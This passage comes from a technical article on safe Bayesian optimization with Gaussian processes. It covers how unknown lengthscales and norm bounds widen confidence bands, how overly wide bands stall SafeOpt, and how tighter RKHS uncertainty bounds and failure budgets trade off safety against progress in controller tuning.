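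Regret also depends only on the inputs that the search tries. A narrow dip that the search never visits does not add to regret, so a no-regret algorithm does not have to locate such dips. SafeOpt, however, has to rule out a dip at an input before evaluating that input.

### The hidden bump

Berkenkamp and colleagues constructed a function on which ordinary hyperparameter estimation fails. It has one input, a norm of 2 and a true lengthscale of 0.1 under a squared-exponential kernel. Most of it is nearly straight, but a single narrow bump contains the global maximum. Their baseline optimizer, which used a fully Bayesian GP, sampled around a local optimum on the smooth side and never found the bump.

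The posterior concentrated on lengthscales about twice the true value, although the hyperprior strongly favoured short ones. The resulting band of two standard deviations did not contain the function. Better sampling would not have helped, because functions drawn from a GP with a stationary kernel usually vary at a similar rate everywhere, so under the model, smoothness in one region is evidence of smoothness in all the others. But a function in the RKHS can be flat in one region and steep in another.

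In 2014, Wang and de Freitas built a similarly misleading function on [0, 1]. It has a broad peak of height 2 at 0.1, with lengthscale 0.1, and a narrow peak of height 4 at 0.9, with lengthscale 0.01. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the narrow peak rises above it only within about 0.035 of its centre. Ten random measurements would all miss this region about half the time. Standard Bayesian optimization had not found the narrow peak after 60 trials, whether it sampled the lengthscales or estimated them by maximum likelihood.

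In these examples, the optimizer only misses a reward. If we turn the functions upside down, the peak becomes a dip that may cross the safety threshold.

Such functions may not be typical. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that maximum-likelihood estimates are often good enough when the function resembles a draw from a GP. When they tuned four settings of a classifier for handwritten digits, all the methods found near-optimal settings quickly. But on the materials-design problems of Ziomek and colleagues, both fitting and sampling gave misleading lengthscales. In control, a performance score has the same shape if it is flat for stable gains and drops steeply at the stability boundary.

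### Two functions that the data cannot tell apart

The hidden bump is a problem for every method that estimates the lengthscale. For example, with a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.1 and v = 1, the bump k(·, x₀) has norm 1 and height 1 at x₀. At a distance of 0.3 from x₀, its height is exp(−0.3²/(2 · 0.1²)) = 0.011.

Suppose the true function is either zero everywhere or −k(·, x₀), which falls to −1 at x₀. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, and all ten measurements are at least 0.3 from x₀. At every measured input, the two functions differ by at most 0.011, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

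The data are therefore almost equally likely under both functions. Even if all ten measurements are exactly 0.3 away, the probability of any outcome differs by at most 27 percentage points between the two cases. This limit holds however the algorithm chooses its inputs outside that distance. It leads to a minimum width for the band:

1. If the function with the dip is the true one, a 95% band must include −1 at x₀ at least 95% of the time.
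2. If the zero function is the true one, the same band must therefore still include −1 at least 67% of the time.
3. In that case it must also include 0 at least 95% of the time, so it includes both values at least 62% of the time.

A valid band thus has a width of at least 1 at x₀ in most repetitions, even though the true function is flat. Repeating the measurements helps only if they are close enough to x₀. An algorithm needs about 320 measurements at a distance of 0.3 to separate the average measurements under the two functions by four standard errors, and about 355,000 at a distance of 0.4.

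A model with a lengthscale of 1 gives a much narrower band. With ten measurements at one input 0.3 from x₀, λ = 0.0025 and β = 2, the lower edge at x₀ is about −0.6. If the safety threshold is −0.7, SafeOpt may try x₀, where the function with the dip equals −1. With the correct lengthscale of 0.1, the lower edge is about −2, so SafeOpt does not try x₀.

A measurement of −1 at x₀ would reveal the mistake, because a function with norm 1 under the lengthscale of 1 can change by at most 0.3 between the two inputs. But the search has to try the unsafe input to get this measurement. No measurement can rule out the shorter lengthscale, because every function that is possible at a lengthscale of 1 is also possible at 0.1 if the norm bound is raised enough.

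Sampling only inside the safe set makes the problem worse. Berkenkamp and colleagues, citing Bull, write that the only way to avoid missing such bumps is to keep exploring until the measurements cover the whole domain. SafeOpt's safety constraint rules this out. If the function varies slowly inside the safe set, the fitted lengthscale will be long and the confidence band narrower, so the search can move further into regions where the function may be steep.

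Data can reveal a dip in time if the search moves in small enough steps. At a distance of 0.2 from x₀, the function with the dip is at −0.14, nearly three times the noise. At 0.1 it is at −0.61, which is still safe. A search that approached x₀ in steps of 0.1 would probably detect the drop before crossing the threshold, whereas a step of 0.3 would skip these points. But choosing the right step size requires a good idea of how short the lengthscale might be.

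Unknown noise makes the warning harder to recognize. Ziomek and colleagues point out that large variations in the measurements can come from either a short lengthscale or a high noise level. Their method assumes a known noise level, and they describe learning both at once as an open problem.

### Confidence bands cannot adapt to unknown smoothness

In a closely related problem without safety constraints, statisticians have asked whether a confidence band can be narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones when the function's smoothness is unknown. Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, showed that the answer is no for estimating a probability density at one point. An interval that must be valid for a whole class of densities can't shrink at a faster rate than one whose length is fixed in advance. The data can determine the centre of the interval but are of little use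 for choosing its length.

*Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2008) extends this to regression, where the data are noisy measurements of a function. Its Theorem 1 uses the same kind of comparison as the example above, but with many possible spikes in different places. Each spike is hard to detect, and not knowing where to look makes it even harder. If α is the permitted failure probability and ε measures how detectable the spikes are, the band's expected width is at least 1 − 2α − 2ε times the height of the lowest spike.

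They also work out the case of functions with Lipschitz constant L. For n evenly spaced measurements with noise variance σ², the minimum expected width is roughly

(L σ² ln n / 2n)^(1/3),

even if the true function is constant. Assuming an L eight times as large therefore doubles the minimum width, whatever the data look like. Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the greatest roughness the user is willing to assume determines the width. They add that such assumptions are hard to check, which makes the widths essentially arbitrary.

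Adaptive estimation is still possible. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011) explain in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* that some estimators approach the true function at the best possible rate without knowing its smoothness. But the user can't tell how close the estimate is, because a band valid for both smooth and rough functions can't shrink at the faster rate when the function is smooth. Their results are for densities, and *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) adapts them to regression. Cai and Low (2004) give a general theory in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, in which the length of an adaptive interval depends on how much a smooth and a rough function can differ at the target while still being hard to tell apart using the data.

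When measurements cover the whole domain, the loss of precision can be moderate. The best rates for functions with one and two derivatives are (ln n/n)^(1/3) and (ln n/n)^(2/5), or about 0.19 and 0.14 after 1,000 measurements, ignoring constants. The loss is larger in safe exploration because there are no measurements beyond the safe set, and more data inside the set may do almost nothing to narrow the band outside it.

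Hoffmann and Nickl also describe a band that does adapt, which they call "dishonest". The band's coverage eventually reaches the stated level for every fixed function, but the sample size required depends on the unknown function. A-GP-UCB's band has the same weakness. It becomes valid after a finite number of trials, but the user doesn't know how many.

Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove that no optimization algorithm can have optimal regret for two levels of kernel smoothness at once. For example, for Matérn kernels with one input and smoothness ν = 3/2 and ν = 1/2, the optimal regret after T trials grows as T^0.625 for the smoother kernel and T^0.75 for the rougher one, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that is optimal for the smoother kernel must have a worst-case regret of at least about T^0.79 for the rougher one,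 which is about 1.5 times the optimum after 10,000 trials, ignoring constants.

That is a small increase in regret, and an existing algorithm, CORRAL, achieves the rate. Average regret still tends to zero for both kernels, so the result supports the optimistic view for regret, but it doesn't provide a band that is valid in the early trials.

These theorems about rates apply most directly to the choice of kernel family. Since a Matérn kernel has the same functions in its RKHS at every lengthscale, changing the lengthscale doesn't change the rate. The two-function example and the Lipschitz result of Genovese and Wasserman are closer to the case of an unknown lengthscale. Hoffmann and Nickl show that, in the function spaces they study, data can't reliably determine an unknown norm bound without further assumptions. Estimating an RKHS norm involves the same difficulty.

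### What makes adaptation possible again

A band can adapt if the user can exclude the functions that cause the trouble. The literature offers several ways to do this:

- **Separation.** Hoffmann and Nickl exclude rough functions that lie too close to a smooth one. They prove that a valid adaptive band exists exactly when the required gap is at least of the order of the band's width for rough functions. In safe exploration, the difference would have to be visible inside the safe set.
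- **Similar behaviour at all scales.** Earlier work by Giné and Nickl assumes that the error of approximating the function at ever finer resolutions shrinks no faster than its smoothness implies. Coarse features then reveal how rough the fine ones are. Safe exploration needs a stronger assumption, that roughness inside the safe set reveals roughness outside it.
- **A known shape.** Low notes that adaptive intervals are possible for some classes with a shape restriction. Some restrictions help with safety directly. If f can only increase with the input, every input above a safe one is safe, whatever the lengthscale. Inputs below it remain uncertain.
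- **A prior.** Hoffmann and Nickl show that the troublesome functions have a vanishingly small probability under some natural priors. A Bayesian can therefore disregard them, at the price of a guarantee that holds only on average over the prior.
- **Weaker coverage.** Genovese and Wasserman allow the band to contain a simplified version of the function without isolated spikes. This is reasonable for describing the main features of a curve, but in safe exploration an isolated downward spike may be the hazard.

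An engineer has to justify any of these conditions with knowledge of the machine, since data from the safe set can't confirm them.

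## When wide bounds stop exploration

Measurements inside the safe set cannot rule out a shorter lengthscale or a larger norm, so the user has to widen the error band to allow for both. As the band widens, the algorithm can certify fewer new inputs as safe, and beyond a certain width it can certify none.

### How far one measurement lets a search move

Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and we have one exact measurement of 1.0 at input 0. The kernel is squared-exponential with v = 1. At a distance d from the measured input, the posterior mean is ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The lower edge of the band is at or above 0 when ρ ≥ β√(1 − ρ²), which is the same as ρ² ≥ β²/(1 + β²). Since ρ² = exp(−d²/ℓ²), the search can move at most

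r = ℓ √ln(1 + 1/β²),

which is roughly ℓ/β.

| Lengthscale ℓ | Scaling factor β | Longest step r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.094 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 204 | 0.001 |

With an exact measurement, β is the norm bound B. An engineer who knows that the lengthscale is 0.8 and the norm is at most 2 can therefore take a step of 0.38. If they know only that the lengthscale is between 0.2 and 0.8, the robust bound uses a lengthscale of 0.2 and a norm bound of 4, and the step is about eight times shorter. The last row uses the Bayesian factor of 204 for the same range. With five inputs, the robust norm bound rises to 64 and the step falls to 0.003, about 120 times shorter than with a known lengthscale.

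The step also depends on how far the measured value is above the threshold. Reducing this margin from 1.0 to 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying β by five. Steps therefore get shorter as the search approaches the safety boundary, and starting from an input whose value is well above the threshold helps as much as a smaller β.

### Why the search stops instead of slowing down

If measurements are exact and the search can try any input in a continuous range, even a very wide band delays the search but doesn't stop it. With β = 204 and ℓ = 0.2, the first step is 0.001. If the second measurement is also exactly 1.0, the two values determine the function's slope very accurately, and the next step is about 16 times as long.

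Noise removes this advantage. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, two measurements 0.001 apart give a slope estimate with an error of about 140, which is too large to be useful. Noise also widens the band at the measured input itself. After a single measurement of 1.0 with λ = 0.01, the lower edge there is above 0 only if β is below about 10, so with a larger β even the starting input is not certified.

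Some versions of SafeOpt keep the starting input in the safe set even when the bound doesn't certify it, and can narrow the band by measuring there again. With β = 20, five measurements averaging 1.0 are enough to certify the starting input. Repeated measurement doesn't work with the Bayesian factor of 204, because that factor grows about as fast as the standard deviation falls.

A coarse grid can stop the search completely. Repeated measurements can at best determine the function's value at an input exactly, so r is the longest possible step from a single input. With β = 20 and ℓ = 0.2, r is 0.01. If the grid points are 0.02 apart, SafeOpt can never certify a neighbour as safe, so it measures the starting input for the rest of its budget.

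An appendix to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives an example of this failure. A safe optimizer searched a simple one-dimensional function using a norm bound five times the true norm. It could not try any input because none counted as safe with high probability.

The grid matters so much because the team's rule for enlarging the safe set subtracts B times the RKHS distance between two inputs from the lower edge of the band. With their Matérn kernel and a lengthscale of 0.1, if the lower edge at one input is 1 above the threshold, the rule can certify other inputs up to about 0.012 away when B = 5, and about 0.0023 away when B = 25. With B = 25, a grid on [0, 1] therefore needs about 430 points. The same spacing needs about 185,000 points in two dimensions, and in eight dimensions the grid would be too large for any computer to store. According to the paper, a coarser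 grid can, in the worst case, leave the safe set empty.

### Fixing β at 2 or 3

Fixing β at a small constant, as is common, avoids this problem. Stenger and colleagues list applications with β = 2 on quadrotors and a rotational drive, and with β = 3 on a Furuta pendulum. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues attributed this practice to the theoretical values of β then available, which were very conservative for control. Control papers often cited the theorem but used a much smaller constant, sometimes without justification.

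Replacing the theoretical factor with a constant β voids the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the theoretical factor grows with the number of measurements. They also object that there is no principled way to derive a constant β from properties of the machine, whereas B, R and δ each have a clear meaning.

The standard bound justifies a small β only under strong assumptions. If λ = R² and δ = 0.05, the noise term alone is at least √(2 ln 20), or about 2.4. The theorem therefore doesn't support β = 2 for any function, and supports β = 3 only for functions with a norm below about 0.6. With a signal variance of 1, any function that reaches 1.0 anywhere has a norm of at least 1, which is too large for β = 3. A larger λ would lower the noise term, but the user would have to choose it for this purpose.

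A band so wide that it admits no new input protects the machine only by preventing exploration. In controller tuning, this means the controller doesn't improve. In predictive control, the result can be worse, since a very wide band may leave no plan that satisfies the constraints, and the system still has to act. An engineer whose search never starts is also likely to reduce β by hand until it does, which removes the guarantee.

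A small constant is defensible if the user treats it as a tuning parameter and doesn't claim the theorem's safety probability. But much of the width in the older formulas comes from loose steps in their derivations and can be removed without reducing safety.

### Narrower bands from the same assumptions

The following example compares several bands. A search has measured its starting input ten times, and the measurements average 1.0. The noise has R = 0.1, and the other settings are ℓ = 0.2, v = 1, B = 2, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

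| Band | β | Longest step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound, largest possible determinant | 9.2 | 0.021 |
| Standard bound, determinant of the actual data | 5.6 | 0.035 |
| Flynn and Reeb, closed form | 4.1 | 0.048 |
| Flynn and Reeb, exact | – | 0.093 |
| Fixed β, no guarantee | 2 | 0.094 |

Bounds based on the maximum information gain assume that the measurements were as informative as possible, which here means ten inputs far apart. In the example, all ten measurements are at the same input, so the determinant computed from them is much smaller, and using it reduces the noise term from 7.2 to 3.6. This particularly helps safe exploration, because its early measurements are always close together.

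Fiedler and colleagues (2021) used the actual determinant and obtained β between 4.2 and 4.9 with a correct squared-exponential kernel and between 4.3 and 5.0 with a Matérn kernel. With the noise term corrected and λ = 0.5, the squared-exponential values would be roughly 5.5 to 6.4, which is still usable.

The paper also used its bound in a predictive controller for a mass-spring-damper system with an unknown friction term. After 100 measurements, the bound left the controller much more room to move than the friction range known beforehand did. But those measurements covered the whole range of speeds, so the example doesn't show how exploration would collect them safely.

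**A tighter confidence set.** Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, keep two conditions on the function separate. Its norm must be at most B, and its values at the measured inputs must be close enough to the measurements. With the settings used here, the second condition is the inequality that Neiswanger and Ramdas derived from a likelihood ratio. At each input x, the band runs from the smallest to the largest value that any function meeting both conditions takes there.

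Adding the two conditions together gives a closed-form band around the posterior mean. If N is the noise term of the standard bound, its scaling factor is

β = √(B² + N²)

instead of B + N. Flynn and Reeb prove that their closed form is always narrower than the standard bound and that of Chowdhury and Gopalan. The saving is at most 29%, when B and N are equal.

Keeping the conditions separate improves the bound much more. In the example, the measurements imply that f is at least 0.88 at the starting input, and the norm bound then limits how fast it can fall. The step is 0.093, almost three times as long as with the standard bound. The user can compute this band by repeating the closed-form calculation with different values of λ and taking the tightest upper and lower limits at each input. Choosing λ after seeing the data is valid because the bands for all values of λ follow from the same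 two conditions.

Flynn and Reeb tested their bounds in optimization without safety constraints, on functions with three inputs and a norm of 10. With a squared-exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 0.5, total regret after 1,000 trials was 32 for their recommended method, 137 for the standard bound and 314 for Chowdhury and Gopalan's. With a lengthscale of 0.2, regret was 491, 1,518 and 1,433 respectively. The recommended method tries only five values of λ, which keeps computing time below 0.02 seconds per trial. Solving the exact problem took more than 15 seconds per trial after 200 trials.

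The example also shows that fixing β = 2 implicitly assumes a bound on the function's norm. If the norm is at most 2, the exact band permits almost the same step as β = 2, so the constant is less risky than the standard bound suggests. If the norm can be as large as 4, the exact band permits a step of only 0.045, and β = 2 allows steps twice as long as it should.

If the noise never exceeds a known limit E, the band can be derived without probability. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) computes the highest and lowest values at x of any function that has a norm of at most B and lies within E of every measurement. Infinitely many functions may meet these conditions, but only their values at x and the measured inputs matter, so the problem becomes a convex optimization over those values. The resulting band is the narrowest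 that these assumptions allow.

The noise can be biased or correlated, which the standard bound does not allow. New data never widen the band, whereas with the standard bound a new measurement raises β and can widen the band at inputs far from it.

A wider bound can rule out an action that a tighter one would permit. Scharnhorst and colleagues checked a planned sequence of control actions for a chemical reactor. A simpler closed-form band crossed the lower limit for one concentration after a single step, so it could not certify the plan. The optimal band stayed within the limits and certified the plan.

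Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, write the optimal band in the familiar form, a posterior mean plus β standard deviations. For a single output with noise limit E, the factor is

β = √( B² + Σᵢ E²/λᵢ − yᵀ(K + Λ)⁻¹y ),

where each measurement has its own noise variance λᵢ in the GP formulas and Λ is the diagonal matrix of these variances. Every positive choice of the λᵢ gives a valid band, and the best choice gives the optimal one. This explains why several earlier closed-form bands are wider than necessary: they fix the λᵢ in advance.

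The method also handles noise limits that differ by direction. In an example based on a quadrotor in wind, Lahr and colleagues scored bounds on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is about as loose as a bound that ignores the data. With 1,000 measurements, Scharnhorst and colleagues' method scored 0.19 on average, because it had to assume the same noise limit in every direction. The closed-form bound in *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) scored 0.71.

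The tighter bounds took longer to compute. Reed and colleagues' bound took 0.05 seconds, Scharnhorst and colleagues' took 2.7 seconds, and the exact solution took about five minutes. A safe search needs the lower bound at every candidate input, so computing the exact solution for 1,000 candidates would take about three and a half days. One option is to use the fast bound for most candidates and compute the exact one only near the edge of the safe set.

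**An unknown lengthscale.** All these methods take the kernel and B as given. When only a range of lengthscales is known, the envelope from the section on candidate kernels can avoid much of the extra width that comes from raising B to cover the whole range. Suppose we divide the range from 0.2 to 0.8 into ten intervals, with the longest lengthscale in each 15% above the shortest. For each interval, we compute a band with the shortest lengthscale and raise B just enough to cover the rest of the interval. One of the ten bands is valid, so their envelope is too. With one input, B rises by 7%, compared with 100% for a single band covering the whole range. With five inputs that share one lengthscale, it rises by 41%, compared with 32-fold for the single band.

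With exact data and five inputs, the first step is then about 0.073 instead of 0.003. It is still much shorter than it would be if the lengthscale were known to be 0.8, because the true lengthscale may be 0.2. Better mathematics can't remove this remaining loss, because it comes from not knowing the lengthscale.

### Smaller norms for smaller regions

A single norm bound for the whole domain has to cover the function's steepest part, even if the search never goes there. Restricting the function to a smaller region never increases its norm and can make it much smaller.

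For example, a function on [0, 1] might stay at 1 up to input 0.8 and then fall in a straight line to −1. With the exponential kernel and θ = 0.5, the formula in the section on estimating the norm gives a norm of 2.6 on the whole interval and 1.3 on [0, 0.8]. After one exact measurement of 1.0, the search can take a step of 0.04 using the global norm, or 0.20 using the local norm as long as it stays inside [0, 0.8].

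*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* builds such regions automatically. Around each measured input, the algorithm places N cubes with widths Δ, 2Δ, ..., NΔ. In each cube, it estimates a separate norm, computes a band from the measurements inside the cube and finds the most uncertain input worth trying. It then tries the most uncertain of these inputs across all cubes. The Furuta pendulum experiment used three cubes per measurement, with Δ = 0.15 on inputs scaled to [0, 1].

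Each cube also has its own grid. With ten points per input, the grid spacing is about 0.1 on the whole domain but about 0.01 in a cube of width 0.1. The finer spacing helps explain why the method made progress in the tasks with six and eight inputs, where ordinary SafeOpt made almost none.

The safety proof is weaker than it looks, however, because the paper states the guarantee for each cube separately, but the algorithm may take its next input from any of them. One cube with an underestimated norm is enough to admit an unsafe input. After 30 measurements, with three cubes per measurement, there are 91 regions including the whole domain, so the failure probabilities add up across regions as well as across rounds.

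A local norm bound must also hold on the part of its region that the search has not yet explored. In the example, the norm of 1.3 is valid only because the region ends before the drop.

### Which overestimates are cheap

A cautious user will overestimate both B and the noise. Scharnhorst and colleagues tested how much this widens the bands, using 100 measurements of a function with two inputs. The measurements were either on an even grid or at random points, and the noise limit was 1 or 5. The table gives the average width of the band.

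| Band | Measurements, noise limit | Baseline | Norm bound doubled | Noise bound doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Grid, 1 | 6.2 | 8.5 (+37%) | 10.3 (+67%) |
| Optimal | Grid, 5 | 20.3 | 24.4 (+20%) | 36.4 (+79%) |
| Optimal | Random, 1 | 14.6 | 20.9 (+43%) | 22.9 (+57%) |
| Optimal | Random, 5 | 40.0 | 52.8 (+32%) | 65.4 (+64%) |
| GP band | Grid, 1 | 605 | 1,205 (+99%) | 787 (+30%) |
| GP band | Grid, 5 | 1,090 | 2,158 (+98%) | 1,367 (+25%) |

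A loose noise bound widens the optimal band more than a loose norm bound does. To see why, suppose ten measurements at one input have noise uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. With the correct limit, they narrow the possible values of f to an interval about 0.04 wide on average, because f must lie within 0.1 of both the highest and lowest readings. With an assumed limit of 0.2, the interval is about 0.24 wide on average, and more measurements can never narrow it below 0.2.

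For the GP band, the order is reversed. Its baseline width is also 54 to 97 times that of the optimal band, but much of this gap probably comes from the choice of λ. Scharnhorst and colleagues used a norm bound B of 1,200 and appear to have set λ to the actual noise variance. At the lower noise level, the average standard deviation was then about 0.25, and multiplying it by B gives a half-width of 300. A much smaller λ would keep the bound valid, shrink this product, and make the width less sensitive to B near the data. The comparison therefore makes the GP band look wider than it needs to be.

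Flynn and Reeb report the same order for their own bounds. Overestimating the noise appeared to have little effect on regret, while overestimating B could make it noticeably worse.

The table averages over a domain that the measurements cover well, whereas a safe search needs the band to be narrow just beyond its data. Even in the table, the norm bound matters more when random placement leaves gaps. At the edge of the safe set it can matter most, even for the optimal band. After a single measurement y with noise limit E, the longest step for a squared-exponential kernel with v = 1 and threshold 0 is

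r = ℓ √( −ln(1 − (y − E)²/B²) ).

With ℓ = 0.2, B = 4, E = 0.05 and y = 1, the step is 0.048. Doubling the noise limit E shortens it to 0.046, while doubling the norm bound B shortens it to 0.024. Overestimating the noise limit therefore has little effect on the step when the measured values are far above the threshold. The effect is larger closer to the threshold, where doubling E shortens the step by a third if y is 0.2 and stops the search if y is 0.1.

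Underestimating the lengthscale shortens the step even more. Halving the lengthscale halves the step and, in the usual robust bound, also multiplies B by √2 for every input dimension. The step is then about 2.8 times shorter with one input and 11 times shorter with five. An engineer with time for only one extra investigation before a safe search should therefore usually investigate the lengthscale, for example in a simulator, and accept a generous noise limit.

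### When a few violations are acceptable

The trade-off changes if a violation does little harm. Stenger and colleagues describe methods with a failure budget, which allow a limited number of violations during the search. They place these methods between safe optimization, where every trial must be acceptable, and constrained optimization, where only the final result must be. Engineers have used the approach on legged robots.

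A fixed β suits this setting much better. If an automatic stop ensures that each violation only loses a trial, many users would accept the violation rates of the 2024 simulations with β = 2 in exchange for a search that makes progress, but they would not accept those rates if a violation destroyed the machine. A search with several constraints can use a valid band for the constraint that protects the hardware and a smaller β for one that only concerns comfort or wear.

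However, a trial stopped early may not give the model a usable measurement. Stenger and colleagues describe two simple remedies. One gives every failed trial a fixed bad score. The other adds artificial data points based on the GP's pessimistic predictions, which steers the search away from the failure without a sudden jump in the scores.

A fixed penalty for failed trials can make the score jump at the boundary between success and failure. Functions in the RKHS of a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel are continuous, so a score with a jump has no finite norm, and no value of B is valid for it. If the search relies on a GP band for safety, the user should keep these penalties out of the data used to compute the band.
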